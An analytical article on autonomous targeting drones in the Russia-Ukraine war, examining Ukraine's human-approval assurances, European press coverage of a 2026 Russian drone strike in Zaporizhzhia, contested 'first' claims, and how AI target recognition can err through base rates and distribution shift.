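People can take part in an attack by setting the weapon's rules, choosing the area, approving the individual target or being able to stop the strike. The table compares Ukraine's ordinary drones that use last-mile guidance, Ukraine's two known sets of tests, and the Russian drone.

| Human part | Ukrainian drone with last-mile guidance | Crimea tests | 2024 test | Zaporizhzhia drone, by the Ukrainian account |
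|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Yes | Presumably | Barely: attack anything found | Yes |
| Choosing the area | Yes | Presumably | Yes | Yes |
| Approving the target | Yes, the pilot marks it | No | No | No |
| Being able to stop the strike | Only while the link holds | Not by radio | No | No, as far as anyone has reported |

If the assurance means that people set the rules and choose the area, it is true of nearly every drone Ukraine flies, including those in the tests, and of the Russian drone as well. It would then give no reason to think that Ukraine's practice differs from what its officials condemned in Zaporizhzhia.

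Some Ukrainian statements are still of this kind. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that any tool can serve good or bad ends and that "in the end, it's the human that decides how to use that tool". That is a reasonable remark about technology, but it offers very little assurance about a weapon, because a person also decides to lay a minefield without deciding whom the mines will kill.

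The assurance is informative if it means that a person approves each target, because that would distinguish an ordinary Ukrainian drone from the Russian one. The Defence Ministry's rule requires this approval in UNITED24 Media's version, and the commander meant the same thing if by "crucial decisions" he meant the choice of target. But the tests in Crimea and near Bakhmut are then hard to reconcile with the assurance, because the software reportedly chose the targets.

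The ability to stop a strike is the hardest of the four to promise, and no Ukrainian source seems to have promised it. Once jamming cuts off the pilot of a drone with last-mile guidance, nobody can call the drone back if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. A claim that a person can always intervene would be false of many drones that Ukraine uses every day, and the tests would matter much less.

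Human approval of targets can be partial. In Operation Spiderweb, operators reportedly approved groups of targets and left the drones some choice within each group. That would satisfy a rule that humans must "verify targets" only if a row of parked bombers counts as one target rather than several.

The most defensible version of Ukraine's assurance is therefore that, in regular use, a person selects or approves the target before the software takes over, though Ukraine has tested weapons for which this is not true. Mako's statement that Ukraine does not "field" autonomous weapons is consistent with this. The broader claim that humans always make the decision can be true only if Fedorov and Kokhanovskyy are both wrong.

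### Regular use and trials

A government can reasonably test a weapon while forbidding its regular use. Armies usually try out equipment before deciding whether to adopt it, and a ministry would have to test autonomous targeting to learn whether it could ever be safe enough. Ukraine also has to defend itself against such drones, and building one is a way to learn how they fail. On this view, Fedorov's remark that the weapon had not gone into mass production supports the assurance, because it suggests that the ministry had kept the drone out of ordinary units.

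But these tests took place in combat. Fedorov spoke of strikes, and the drones near Bakhmut were sent to kill. An armed drone is just as dangerous to people within its reach whether its operators regard the flight as a trial or as routine. If there is an exception for trials, there is no public information on how many drones it allows, where they may fly or who must approve them.

The exception also complicates Ukraine's complaint against Russia, because Ukrainian air defence officials describe the Russian flights over Zaporizhzhia as tests. If calling something a test were enough to excuse the lack of human approval, it would excuse Russia too.

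Ukraine can still object to the strike on other grounds. The Russian drones were flying at gas stations in a city, while the test near Bakhmut was against soldiers at the front line. That is a large moral difference, but it concerns what people chose to attack rather than how much they left to the software. Fedorov didn't tell the newspaper where in Crimea the Ukrainian drones flew or what they flew at, and Crimea has civilians too. Scale may be another difference. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian drone specialist, described Russian use as massive, and Fedorov described a weapon that was not yet in mass production, but neither gave figures.

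The test near Bakhmut may not have broken Ukraine's rule. Brizard refers to the ministry's "current" rules, and if they date from after mid-2024, they didn't apply to that test. The tests in Crimea are harder to explain by timing, because Fedorov described them as ongoing. Either the rule allows trials, or somebody had permission to ignore it, or it is less strict than the company representatives suggested.

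### Why Ukraine wants more autonomy

The most immediate reason is jamming, in which the other side drowns out the radio signal that links an ordinary drone to its pilot. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, flying against a Russian drone team that had apparently moved into warehouses in the border village of Borysivka. Another pilot had already tried twice to hit the place with standard quadcopters, which are vulnerable to jamming.

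Lipa's target illustrates a second reason, the danger to pilots, because the people in the warehouses flew drones too. Kramer reports that pilots have become prime targets as drones have taken over the battlefield. The crew of a drone that needs no pilot could launch it and leave, instead of staying near the front and sending radio signals that might give away their position.

Fedorov's own argument is mainly about saving soldiers' lives. He told Kramer in July that robots and drones should do the fighting "wherever possible". Ukraine's army is outnumbered, and either side's drones can kill anyone on foot or in a vehicle within a zone more than 18 miles wide along the front. He said sensors, drones and machine guns on automatic turrets could replace most of the infantry there. He expected remote piloting to come first, then autonomous systems that attack targets, and eventually autonomous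 drones fighting each other.

These are serious reasons, but most of them support keeping people away from the front or automating navigation, and only partly support letting software choose whom or what to strike. Remote control already takes soldiers out of the trenches. The largest gain with a figure attached comes from navigation: strikes succeed three to four times as often when the drone can navigate by itself, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone that navigates by itself can still be limited to attacking what a pilot has marked.

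Letting software choose targets has a military advantage when the pilot can't get the drone close enough to mark one. If jamming cuts the link two kilometres from the target and the software can only lock on from 500 metres, last-mile guidance is useless. A drone sent deep into occupied territory may have the same problem over a much longer distance, which could be why Ukraine held its tests in Crimea. Autonomy would also let Ukraine fly drones without a trained pilot for each one, which is important for an army short of people.

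Better software can also make it easier for a pilot to approve the target before the drone flies into jamming. CSIS reports that the range at which drones recognise and lock on to targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to as much as two in ideal conditions. The longer the range, the earlier the pilot can approve the target. Jamming doesn't affect drones on fibre-optic cable, and their pilots see the target until impact, but the cable limits how far the drones can fly and doesn't free up the pilot. Ukraine has both alternatives, which weakens the claim that jamming leaves it no choice.

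Fedorov has also made a more sweeping argument. In an interview published in May in *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026), while he was still minister, he said, "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons," and that countries possessing them would be protected. The comparison doesn't work very well. Nuclear weapons deter partly because few states can build them and one can destroy a city. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs a few hundred dollars, and Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other even though both have such drones. A better argument would be that Ukraine can't risk being the only side without them.

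He also told Kramer that the risks are "not as high as you think", and his aides said that the technology was then focused mostly on identifying military equipment, not soldiers. That restriction is meaningful because a tank is far easier to recognise as a military target than a person is, and software that attacked only tanks would put fewer civilians at risk. But the aides qualified it with "mostly" and "for now". The ministry was also offering companies from allied countries a library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos for training AI, on condition that Ukraine received the resulting models. Some of the footage shows how people run or hide as a drone closes in on them. Companies could use it for many purposes, including teaching software to follow a person.

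The position seems popular, but the evidence is indirect. Kramer cites a July survey in which 72 per cent of Ukrainians opposed Fedorov's dismissal. Respondents may like him for buying drones and quarrelling with generals without having a view on whether a drone should pick its own target.

### Whether human approval is an illusion

Andrew Hoskins, professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because the system almost always pressures operators to defer to the AI's speed and authority. On this view, the person approving the target would add little even if Ukraine followed its rule perfectly.

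Hoskins illustrated the pressure with the example of an operator judging a target the AI has proposed. He argued that if the operator agrees and the AI is right, everybody is happy, but if the operator disagrees and turns out to be right, it changes nothing overall.

Taken literally, the second half is wrong, since an operator who correctly refuses a strike may have saved someone's life. It makes more sense as a point about incentives. An operator who correctly refuses a strike gets no credit and rarely finds out that the refusal was right, because there is nothing to see afterward. If the operator refuses and the AI was correct, an enemy vehicle escapes and somebody may ask why. An operator who agrees with a mistaken AI can say that the system recommended the strike. Most people would therefore learn to agree, particularly if they had only seconds to decide.

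Hoskins's objection applies only when the machine recommends a target before a person chooses one. In the demonstration that NPR watched, a pilot with the call sign Professor found a car on a dirt road and selected it himself. The software then locked on, he let go of the control stick, and the drone followed the car. Professor had no recommendation to defer to, so the objection would not have applied to that flight. A colleague with the call sign Stab, who heads the company's testing, said that humans select the target.

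The objection is much stronger against software that points targets out to the pilot. Kramer gives the example of AI that helps a pilot pick out a camouflaged tank in a forest, and in May he called target recognition the most helpful use of the technology in Ukraine. A pilot who couldn't see the tank without help can't easily check that it is one. CSIS counts it as an advantage that the software can see through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but this also makes human verification less meaningful. As recognition improves and works from further away, operators will probably have to accept more of its results without being able to check them, so their approval could mean less each year even if Ukraine always follows its rule.

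Even an operator who usually approves targets automatically can catch obvious mistakes, because a person can notice things that the software has no category for. A program that recognises propane tanks may be unable to register a queue of cars beside them, which an operator looking at the same picture would see at once. The usefulness of this check depends on how often Ukrainian operators overrule the software and how often they are right to, and no figures on either seem to be public.

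Human approval also protects civilians only if the human wants to protect them, which limits Ukraine's assurance even when operators don't defer to machines. Pilots presumably flew most of the short-range drones that killed civilians near the front in July.

Hoskins does not conclude that Ukraine should give up battlefield AI. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," he said, and he expects this always to conflict with international law to some extent. If he is right, Ukraine will probably keep the rule only as long as it can defend itself while following it.

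### The position by December 2026

Fedorov's successor does not appear to have said publicly whether the Crimea tests continue or whether the rule on human verification still stands. The government also does not seem to have published the rule, or responded in detail to the comparison between its tests and the drone in Zaporizhzhia. When Fedorov left office, he told Kramer that his dismissal might slow the shift towards robotic warfare but would not stop it. He was defending his own record, though nothing since then suggests that Ukraine has changed direction.

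The NPR report of 29 October is the most recent detailed account of Ukrainian practice. The Fourth Law's drone, trained on hours of combat footage, can recognise vehicles, light armoured vehicles, tanks and flying objects, a list that doesn't include people. Stab insisted that safeguards would keep the drones from going rogue, and Azhnyuk compared the drones to calculators.

Azhnyuk also said that this kind of software lets a drone navigate without a human, fly towards a target autonomously, or "choose a target autonomously". He did not say that his company's drones use all of these functions in combat. But a drone that follows a marked car may not need a new airframe to look for one itself, since it already has the camera, the computer and the ability to recognise a vehicle. An outsider who examined a Lupynis after a strike would need the software, and probably a record of the flight, to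 tell whether a pilot had marked the target. Investigators had the same difficulty with the Molniya. Mako notes that weapons operating without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

President Zelensky, whose government is responsible for the rule, has warned the United Nations that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

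## The warnings and how European newspapers carried them

The most widely repeated warning about the strike came from the New York Times report. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences in Zaporizhzhia, told Kramer that the drone was "a risk for the whole world" and that "in a few years, we will be living in a 'Terminator' movie". He said this was no joke, because machines were deciding to strike. Within three days, news outlets in Romania, Norway and Slovakia had repeated the line.

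Minaiev's job is to stop these drones, so he knows them first-hand. Air defence commanders were also the first to suspect, from the missing antennas and the Nvidia modules, that the drones were autonomous. But he is an officer in a country that depends on foreign help, so he has a reason to describe a danger to Ukraine as a danger to everyone. His experience of shooting down drones also doesn't make him an authority on what AI will do in a few years.

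### What the warning claims

Minaiev makes at least three claims in a few sentences. He says outright that machines already decide what to strike. His phrase "the whole world" implies that the technology will spread beyond this war. His reference to the film implies that people will lose control of it, since in the film a military AI turns on the people who built it and sends robots to hunt the survivors.

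If the Ukrainian account of the code is right, the software decided which individual object to hit at the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, which is a smaller decision than Minaiev's words suggest. It may also have affected whether the strike went ahead, for instance if it was programmed to fly on when it found no tank, but nobody has reported what it would have done in that case.

There is better evidence that the technology is spreading. Nvidia told Kramer that the Jetson Orin is a consumer-grade product it sells to students, developers and startups. The Insider reports that the module Ukrainian military intelligence found in the Monokhrom cruise missile dated from March 2025, after Western countries had imposed sweeping export restrictions. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive via China, and Nvidia says it can't track each device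 after it is resold. If sanctions can't keep such a cheap computer out of Russian missiles, they probably won't stop other buyers from getting it.

Besides the computer, though, anyone building such a drone needs software that recognises the target, images of the terrain and a way to make the drone fly itself. Russia has a large arms industry and its drone still hit a wall, so the strike is little guide to what a militia could do with the same module. But Russia left the code unencrypted, so anyone who recovers an intact drone may be able to study and perhaps copy it. Ukraine has recovered some, and has tested self-targeting drones of its own. "A few years" therefore seems, if anything, too long an estimate for the spread of these weapons among well-equipped armies. The strike is weak evidence either way about how soon others could build them.

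The strike offers the least support for the idea that people will lose control. The Russian operators gave up control of this drone when they launched it, apparently on purpose, since they sent it without a radio link. But giving up control of one small weapon for the length of a flight is very different from losing control of an arsenal. Nobody has suggested that the software disobeyed the people who programmed it. Amprazis (2026) wrote in *Ρώσικο AI drone έσπειρε τον θάνατο σε αμάχους στην Ουκρανία*, on the Greek technology site Techmaniacs, that the drone left its course when the AI lost control, but Kramer reported only that it crashed while trying to navigate toward the station.

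People could more plausibly lose control by giving it up than through a machine rebelling. A month after the Times report, McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* in the American magazine Salon, described a worry that battlefield incentives would push human targeting aside completely. On this view, people hand over decisions one weapon at a time because jamming makes pilots less useful and the enemy is doing the same. Tests by both armies within a few months of each other fit that worry fairly well. But a complete handover is still some way off, since last-mile guidance is the only machine vision in large-scale use, according to Meduza.

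Two months before Minaiev brought up the film, another Ukrainian, Kokhanovskyy, had spoken of "Terminator mode" in Ukraine's own test drones.

### What each outlet kept

The Romanian news site HotNews carried the story on the evening of 24 August. Its headline, *„Peste câțiva ani, vom trăi într-un film Terminator”* (Pricop, 2026), is Minaiev's forecast, followed by the words "warning after a drone completely controlled by AI killed three people in Ukraine". The headline omits that the warning came from Minaiev, a Ukrainian officer, and that the drone was Russian.

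The Slovak news channel ta3 went further, presenting one colonel's forecast as its own statement in the headline *Svet je bližšie k nočnej more z Terminátora* (2026), or "the world is closer to the Terminator nightmare". The article itself is more careful. It gives Minaiev's name, rank and post, prints his warning in bold, and attributes the account of the drone's autonomy to experts and Ukrainian officials.

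The German broadcaster n-tv took a different line with *Die Drohne entscheidet selbst, wen sie tötet* ("The drone decides for itself whom it kills"; Niemeyer, 2026). Its summary raises the question of whether machines will soon hunt people on their own. The title is wrong about this drone, though the question about the future is fair. By the Ukrainian account, the drone's software was most likely looking for propane tanks, and it did not pick out the three people who died. A drone trained to recognise "person" as a target class could decide whom to kill, but nobody has reported finding that class in this drone's code.

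NTB, Norway's national news agency, was more cautious. Tu.no published its text as *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) ("Russia is testing fully AI-controlled attack drones, according to Ukraine"), and the line below the headline repeats the attribution. NTB quotes Minaiev's warning in full, names him, and cites Bondar on the Nvidia module.

But NTB leaves out Ukraine's tests, which makes another of its sentences misleading. The agency writes that both countries had used AI in drones earlier in the war, but only to hit a target that an operator had chosen. Kramer said this about the older drone models, and later described Ukraine's self-targeting drones. Without that later passage, a Norwegian reader would reasonably conclude that only Russia had gone further.

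NTB also made a smaller mistake about the evidence. It says investigators could see images and mapping that the drone had made along the way, but Kramer wrote that the images had been loaded onto the module beforehand. Pictures taken during a flight would be a record of it and might show what the drone was steering toward. Nobody has claimed to have such a record for 6 July.

Meduza, an exiled Russian news outlet, listed the evidence item by item and reported that Ukraine was conducting its own tests in Crimea, but left out both Minaiev and Bondar. Its article is the most useful of the short accounts for judging the claim, although it conveys little of the Ukrainian commanders' alarm.

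The Lithuanian news site Lrytas took its version from Meduza's summary of the New York Times report. *Visiškai autonominis Rusijos DI dronas su „Nvidia“ moduliu Ukrainoje nužudė tris civilius* (2026) credits Meduza and keeps the report's conclusion and the Crimea tests, but it omits most of the evidence, including the drone group's radio silence and the unencrypted code. It also omits Meduza's caution about the fatal drone's missing wreckage.

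The Insider, another Russian outlet, quoted Bondar but not Minaiev, and did not mention Ukraine's tests. It added material on supply routes and the cruise missile, so its story was as much about sanctions as about autonomy.

Ukrainian outlets had the most reason to repeat the warning, but they did not all lead with it. The English-language Euromaidan Press put the readable software in its headline, and its article, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026), said that the code with the drone's list of targets could be read. The technology site dev.ua did quote Minaiev. *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, on the news site ZN.ua, reported that the minicomputer, not a human, had decided to strike the gas station, which contradicts Kramer's account that people chose the station.

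This section also includes two American outlets, the news site Semafor and the conservative Daily Wire, because they changed Kramer's claims more than most of the European ones did. Semafor's article is *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), and the Daily Wire's is Kruta's *Drone Guided Fully By AI Kills Three Civilians*. The table compares six accounts.

| Outlet | Minaiev's warning | Ukraine's own self-targeting tests | What it called a "first" |
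|---|---|---|---|
| NTB | Quoted in full, named | Left out | Documented killing of civilians by fully AI-controlled drones |
| Meduza | Left out | Reported | Nothing |
| Lrytas | Left out | Reported, via Meduza | Nothing |
| The Insider | Left out | Left out | Documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system |
| Semafor | Quoted, commander unnamed | Left out | Russian-inflicted deaths without a human in the loop |
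| Daily Wire (Kruta) | Quoted in full, named | Left out | Civilian deaths from a drone with fully autonomous targeting |

None of the six articles carried both the warning and Ukraine's tests. This may be an accident of editing. Minaiev speaks near the top of Kramer's article and the passage on Ukraine comes much later, so someone condensing it from the top down would keep the first and lose the second. Six articles are also a small sample, and Lrytas was following Meduza. Whatever the reason, "Machines are making decisions to strike" sounds like an accusation against Russia unless readers also learn that Minaiev's own side has tested such machines. With that context, it is a warning about both armies, which better fits the phrase "a risk for the whole world".

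All six also left out Kramer's report that some experts think future weapons should be required to have AI, because a weapon that can look before it strikes may be safer than an unguided shell. Coverage did include arguments against autonomous weapons, but altered them. Kramer attributed to rights groups the objection that these weapons leave robots to interpret international law. Semafor attributed much the same objection to "analysts", which makes a campaigning position sound like a neutral finding. Kruta stated as fact that AI is far less likely to be able to tell civilians from soldiers, whereas Kramer had written that opponents argue such drones may be more prone to mistakes.

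### The claim of a "first"

Bondar claimed only that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians. The Insider kept all of those qualifiers. Tom's Hardware, an American site for computer enthusiasts, also kept them in its headline, *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which made the headline very long.

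Other outlets dropped some of the qualifiers. NTB and ta3 left out "Russian", and so presented the strike as the first documented case for any country. Kruta dropped "documented" as well. The American news site Newser ran the headline "Wartime First: Autonomous Drone Kills Civilians", which is preserved in PULSE's *Wartime First* (2026). Semafor kept "Russian" but dropped "civilian" and "documented". CNN Brasil dropped nearly all the qualifiers. The summary of Amprazis's Greek article calls the strike the first confirmed lethal AI attack without human approval, but the article then contradicts this by describing it as yet another confirmed attack, following the news about Ukraine's autonomous drones.

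Semafor's version is the easiest to refute, because landmines kill with no human in the loop, and Russian mines had killed people in Ukraine long before July 2026. Semafor presumably meant AI-guided weapons, but its wording isn't limited to them.

The usual counterexample to the broadest claims is the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in the UN panel's 2021 report on Libya. The episode dates from March 2020, during the country's civil war. According to the CNET article excerpted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, the panel wrote that "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating forces. The forces belonged to Khalifa Haftar, a commander fighting the Turkish-backed government. CNET said it was thought to be the first recorded attack by an autonomous drone.

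If the Kargu-2 chose its own targets in Libya and killed somebody, the strike in Zaporizhzhia wasn't the first lethal attack of its kind. But neither condition is established. The manufacturer disputes that the drone was autonomous, and the word "remotely" suggests that somebody may have been controlling it. Even if the drone could attack autonomously, it may not have done so that day. The CNET summary says only that it "possibly killed" soldiers. The Libyan case is therefore a good reason not to call Zaporizhzhia the first such attack, though it doesn't prove that an earlier one took place.

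The Libyan case has little bearing on NTB and ta3's claim that this was the first documented killing of civilians by any country's autonomous drone, because the reported targets in Libya were military forces and their convoys. The claim may well be accurate, but it goes beyond what Bondar said, and checking it would require looking at other wars, which none of these articles did.

Ukraine's 2024 test near Bakhmut is another candidate for the first killing by an autonomous drone. In June, Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) had already announced that fully autonomous AI drones had killed soldiers there for the first time in history. In Small Wars Journal, Gerald Mako wrote more carefully that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against human targets in combat. Even that is doubtful, since the UN panel's report on Libya had been public for five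 years.

The claim of a "first" has now appeared at least three times, in 2021, in June 2026 and in August 2026. Part of the problem is that the evidence differs in kind each time. The Libyan case rests on a statement from a UN body that was not a party to the war, but no victims have been named and the account of how the drone worked is disputed. The case near Bakhmut rests on one developer's word and an inference from other drones' later footage. In Zaporizhzhia, the evidence includes three named victims, recovered hardware and a description of the code, though most of it comes from one side in the war. "The best-documented case so far" would be easier to defend than "the first", because it could still be true if an earlier case were discovered.

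It is quite possible that earlier deaths caused by Russian autonomous drones will be discovered. The Insider notes that nobody had reported deaths from Russia's earlier tests, but investigators who found only fragments of a drone might have had no reason to suspect it was autonomous.

### Accounts that machines wrote

The AI-generated entry in the OECD incident monitor was wrong about who chose the gas station. The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it could. The entry classifies the strike as an incident because "the article explicitly states" that an autonomous system made the targeting decisions and because the AI's role in the deaths was "direct and causal".

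The first reason presents a newspaper's attributed claim as an established fact. The second doesn't account for the wall. A piloted drone that crashed in the same spot would have killed the same people, so it is unclear how much the software's choice of target contributed to the deaths, compared with its steering or the decision to attack a gas station. "Incident" may still be the right category, since software was apparently flying the drone when it crashed, but that argument isn't in the entry.

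The page carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official views of the OECD or its member countries. Readers who see the OECD's name at the top could easily miss the notice and mistake the page for OECD confirmation.

PULSE, a site that tracks how fast news spreads, automatically generated its brief on the Newser article from coverage data, without using the article's text. The brief described the story as "generating significant coverage" but counted one article from one source.

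## What can go wrong when AI picks the target

Many commentators warned in the week after the Times report that AI makes mistakes, but they meant different kinds of mistakes. Software can mistake a tractor for a tank, or identify a real tank but miss the family walking past it. It can fail to steer, or work well in summer and badly in fog. It can also do exactly what its operators wanted when they wanted something unlawful, which isn't a software mistake. These failures need different remedies, and the 6 July strike is evidence of only some of them.

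On 25 August, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, published the most prominent warning of the week, a joint appeal for new rules on autonomous weapons. They wrote that advanced technologies were increasing the risk to civilians. Their warning was also one of the least specific, because they did not mention the strike or describe how an AI weapon might go wrong. Journalists and campaigners gave those details, usually in a sentence or two.

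### Mistaking one object for another

A false positive occurs when the software mistakes something else for its target. On 29 August, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi gave one of the fuller lists of causes: weather, smoke, camouflage, unusual objects and damaged infrastructure can all confuse computer vision. It added that a decoy could draw a drone away from its real target. Mathrubhumi cited no tests, but these are familiar weaknesses of image recognition. In *AI in modern weapons*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, an expert named Prylypko says that errors in the training data can also lead a system to misidentify an object or miss it altogether.

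The journalist Nick Turse raised the same worry on 26 August, in his introduction to Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) in The Intercept. He described a reported Ukrainian plan to shut Moscow's airports with nightly swarms of around 1,000 autonomous drones. Each drone would compare stored aerial maps with its camera's view and dive at whatever resembled its target. "You can imagine the many mistakes that could be made," Turse wrote, but he gave no examples. A drone looking for a fuel depot might, for instance, pick out a similar row of tanks at a factory next door. Ukraine had not carried out the plan when he wrote.

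Examples from combat are hard to interpret. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The software may have mistaken the debris for the vehicle, which would be a false positive, or the steering may have failed. The drone was apparently using last-mile guidance, so a person had probably chosen the vehicle. That left the software an easier task than finding a target by itself, but the drone still missed.

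Nobody has reported a false positive in Zaporizhzhia. The drone hit a wall on its way to the station, and nobody has established what its software was tracking when it hit, so the strike is very weak evidence of how well the software recognized targets.

### Why a high test score can still mean many wrong targets

In an invented example, an area holds 10 tanks and 1,000 other objects, such as cars, tractors and sheds. The software finds 95 per cent of the tanks and mistakes 2 per cent of the other objects for tanks. On average, it will report 9.5 real tanks and 20 false ones. Only 32 per cent of those detections are right, so a drone that attacked one at random would hit the wrong thing about two times in three.

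The same software would look very good in a test report, because it classifies about 98 per cent of the 1,010 objects correctly, mostly by ignoring 980 of the sheds and cars.

Tanks are rare in this area, so a small error rate across 1,000 objects produces more false tanks than there are real ones. Finding more of the real tanks hardly helps, because even if the software found all 10, only a third of its detections would be right. Reducing false matches helps much more. If the software mistakes only 0.1 per cent of the other objects for tanks, it reports one false tank, and about 90 per cent of its detections are right.

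The share of detections that are correct equals the number of real targets found divided by the total number of detections, real and false. The table applies this formula to some variations on the example.

| What the software searches | Other objects mistaken for tanks | Real tanks found | False tanks | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tanks, 1,000 other objects | 2% | 9.5 | 20 | 32% |
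| 10 tanks, 1,000 other objects | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 tanks, 20 other objects | 2% | 9.5 | 0.4 | 96% |
| No tanks, 1,000 other objects | 2% | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| A test set of 500 tanks and 500 other objects | 2% | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The last row shows how a developer could honestly report excellent results for software that, in the field, would be wrong in two out of three detections. Half of the test pictures show tanks, but only about one per cent of the objects in the area are tanks. The row with no tanks shows a worse case, in which the enemy has driven away. Every detection is then false, and a drone that must attack something will attack something it has mistaken for a tank.

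Real software usually gives each detection a confidence score, so operators can set the drone to attack only very close matches. That reduces the number of false targets, but the drone will also fly past more real ones. A person who checked the detections would help too, unless they simply deferred to the machine. If they accepted every real tank and rejected nine in ten of the false ones, 83 per cent of the approved targets would be real tanks.

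Errors are also often less random than in the example. If the software misidentifies a certain model of tractor once, it will probably do so again. Every drone in a swarm running the same program may make the same mistake, which is less likely with ten human pilots.

A narrow search area is one of the best protections against false positives, as the row with only 20 other objects shows. Autonomous weapons may have caused less alarm at sea because a stretch of sea usually has far fewer objects than a stretch of suburb, although some of them may be civilian ships. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, describes an American anti-ship missile that crews can fire in the general direction of a group of enemy ships and that then picks the most valuable one by itself.

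The Russian operators probably made a recognition error less likely by sending the drone to one gas station, but that station was full of civilians.

### Conditions missing from the training images

All of these percentages assume that the software performs in the field as it did in testing. Often it doesn't, because conditions in the field differ from the images it was trained on. Researchers call this distribution shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that it is a particular challenge for drones and satellites, which may encounter visual conditions their developers didn't anticipate. In August, Mathrubhumi similarly warned that a weapon's model trained on one set of images may perform poorly in a different environment.

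*Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) reports that fog blurs or hides objects' features in drone images, which lowers detection accuracy, and describes the problem as largely unexplored. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), a study of software that spots drones from the ground, says that developers build and test most such systems in clear air. It describes one large exception for images taken from above, a collection called HazyDet, which contains about 383,000 labelled objects in real and simulated hazy scenes.

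According to Kushnikov, the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained "in virtual reality". Training software in simulation makes sense because real images are expensive. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) points out that collecting and labelling them for every season and kind of weather is costly and hard to control, and that performance can drop substantially in conditions the developers did not cover.

*SimD3* (2026) gives some idea of how much simulated images in a test can inflate a detection program's scores. The researchers created artificial images of small drones, adding birds to make detection harder, and trained YOLOv5m, a widely used object-detection program, on a mixture of these and real images. On a test that also mixed artificial and real images, the program found 81 per cent of the drones, and 10 per cent of its detections were false. On real images alone, it found 58 per cent of the drones,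 and 26 per cent of its detections were false.

A modified version of the program did better on both tests and reduced the problem considerably, but it still performed worse on the real images. The share of drones it found fell from 91 to 73 per cent, and the share of its detections that were correct fell from 97 to 90 per cent.

These figures are not a reliable estimate of the Russian drone's error rate. The programs were looking for small drones, which are harder to see than a propane tank. The real images may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to simulation. And an attacking drone's target grows larger in the picture as the drone approaches, which gives the software more chances to correct itself. But the programs had trained on real images from the same collection as the real test images. A weapon sent to an unfamiliar city wouldn't have that help, and people may be trying to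 fool it.

The need to ask what was in the test does carry over to weapons. A claim that a drone recognises its targets 90 per cent of the time means little without knowing the season, weather and place of the test, and what share of the pictures were simulated.

Even with that information, it would be hard to predict every condition that might cause trouble. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls many AI weapons black boxes and says that machine-learning systems respond to countless stimuli in their surroundings. Developers can test for conditions they think of, such as fog, but it is harder to anticipate and test for something like a tarpaulin reflecting the evening sun in a way that misleads the system.

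Unfamiliar conditions may have played a part on 6 July. The drone navigated by stored pictures of the terrain, and bombardment changes how a city looks. If a building on the route no longer matched its picture, the drone could have drifted off course. But nobody has reported that this happened, or what the weather was like.

### Failing to notice people beside the right target

Software can identify its target correctly and still kill a bystander. Mathrubhumi warned that an autonomous system may identify a propane tank without knowing whether civilians are nearby. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), a legal news report on the UN and Red Cross appeal, listed situations a machine might not handle: a fighter surrendering, a wounded soldier who is out of the battle, or civilians in the area.

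The percentages in the invented example don't measure this danger, because each of the 9.5 correct detections would still count as correct if a bus were parked beside the target.

To spare people near its target, a drone would need to recognise them, which many object detectors can do. It would also need a rule to stop when it saw them, and it would have to see them in time. A camera can't see someone inside a car or under the roof of a gas station. Recognising people can also make a weapon more dangerous, because the drone can be programmed to attack the people it detects instead of stopping. Staples wrote in *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026) that nothing prevents the next drone from being trained on people.

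In Zaporizhzhia, at least one person may have been in plain view. Kramer writes that Tetiana Bubynets ran for her life. It isn't known whether the drone's camera picked her up, whether its software could recognise a person, or whether it was programmed to respond if it did. She might have lived if the drone had been able to detect her and turn away in time, so the lack of any reported safeguard matters, though the collision with the wall is a separate failure.

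### Failing to steer

The only visible error on 6 July was that the drone hit a wall instead of the propane tanks, and some of the commentary overlooked it. On 28 August, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians*, on the website Futurism, that one such drone had been able to pick out propane tanks and strike them. Staples noted in September that the drone had missed.

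The two versions imply different failures. If the drone had struck the tanks, its software would have worked as the Russians intended, and the deaths would have resulted from their choice of target. It reportedly hit a wall instead, which is a more basic failure. Staples is closer to the original report, though "missed" suggests that the drone had already begun its attack on the tanks. Kramer wrote only that it crashed while trying to navigate toward the station.

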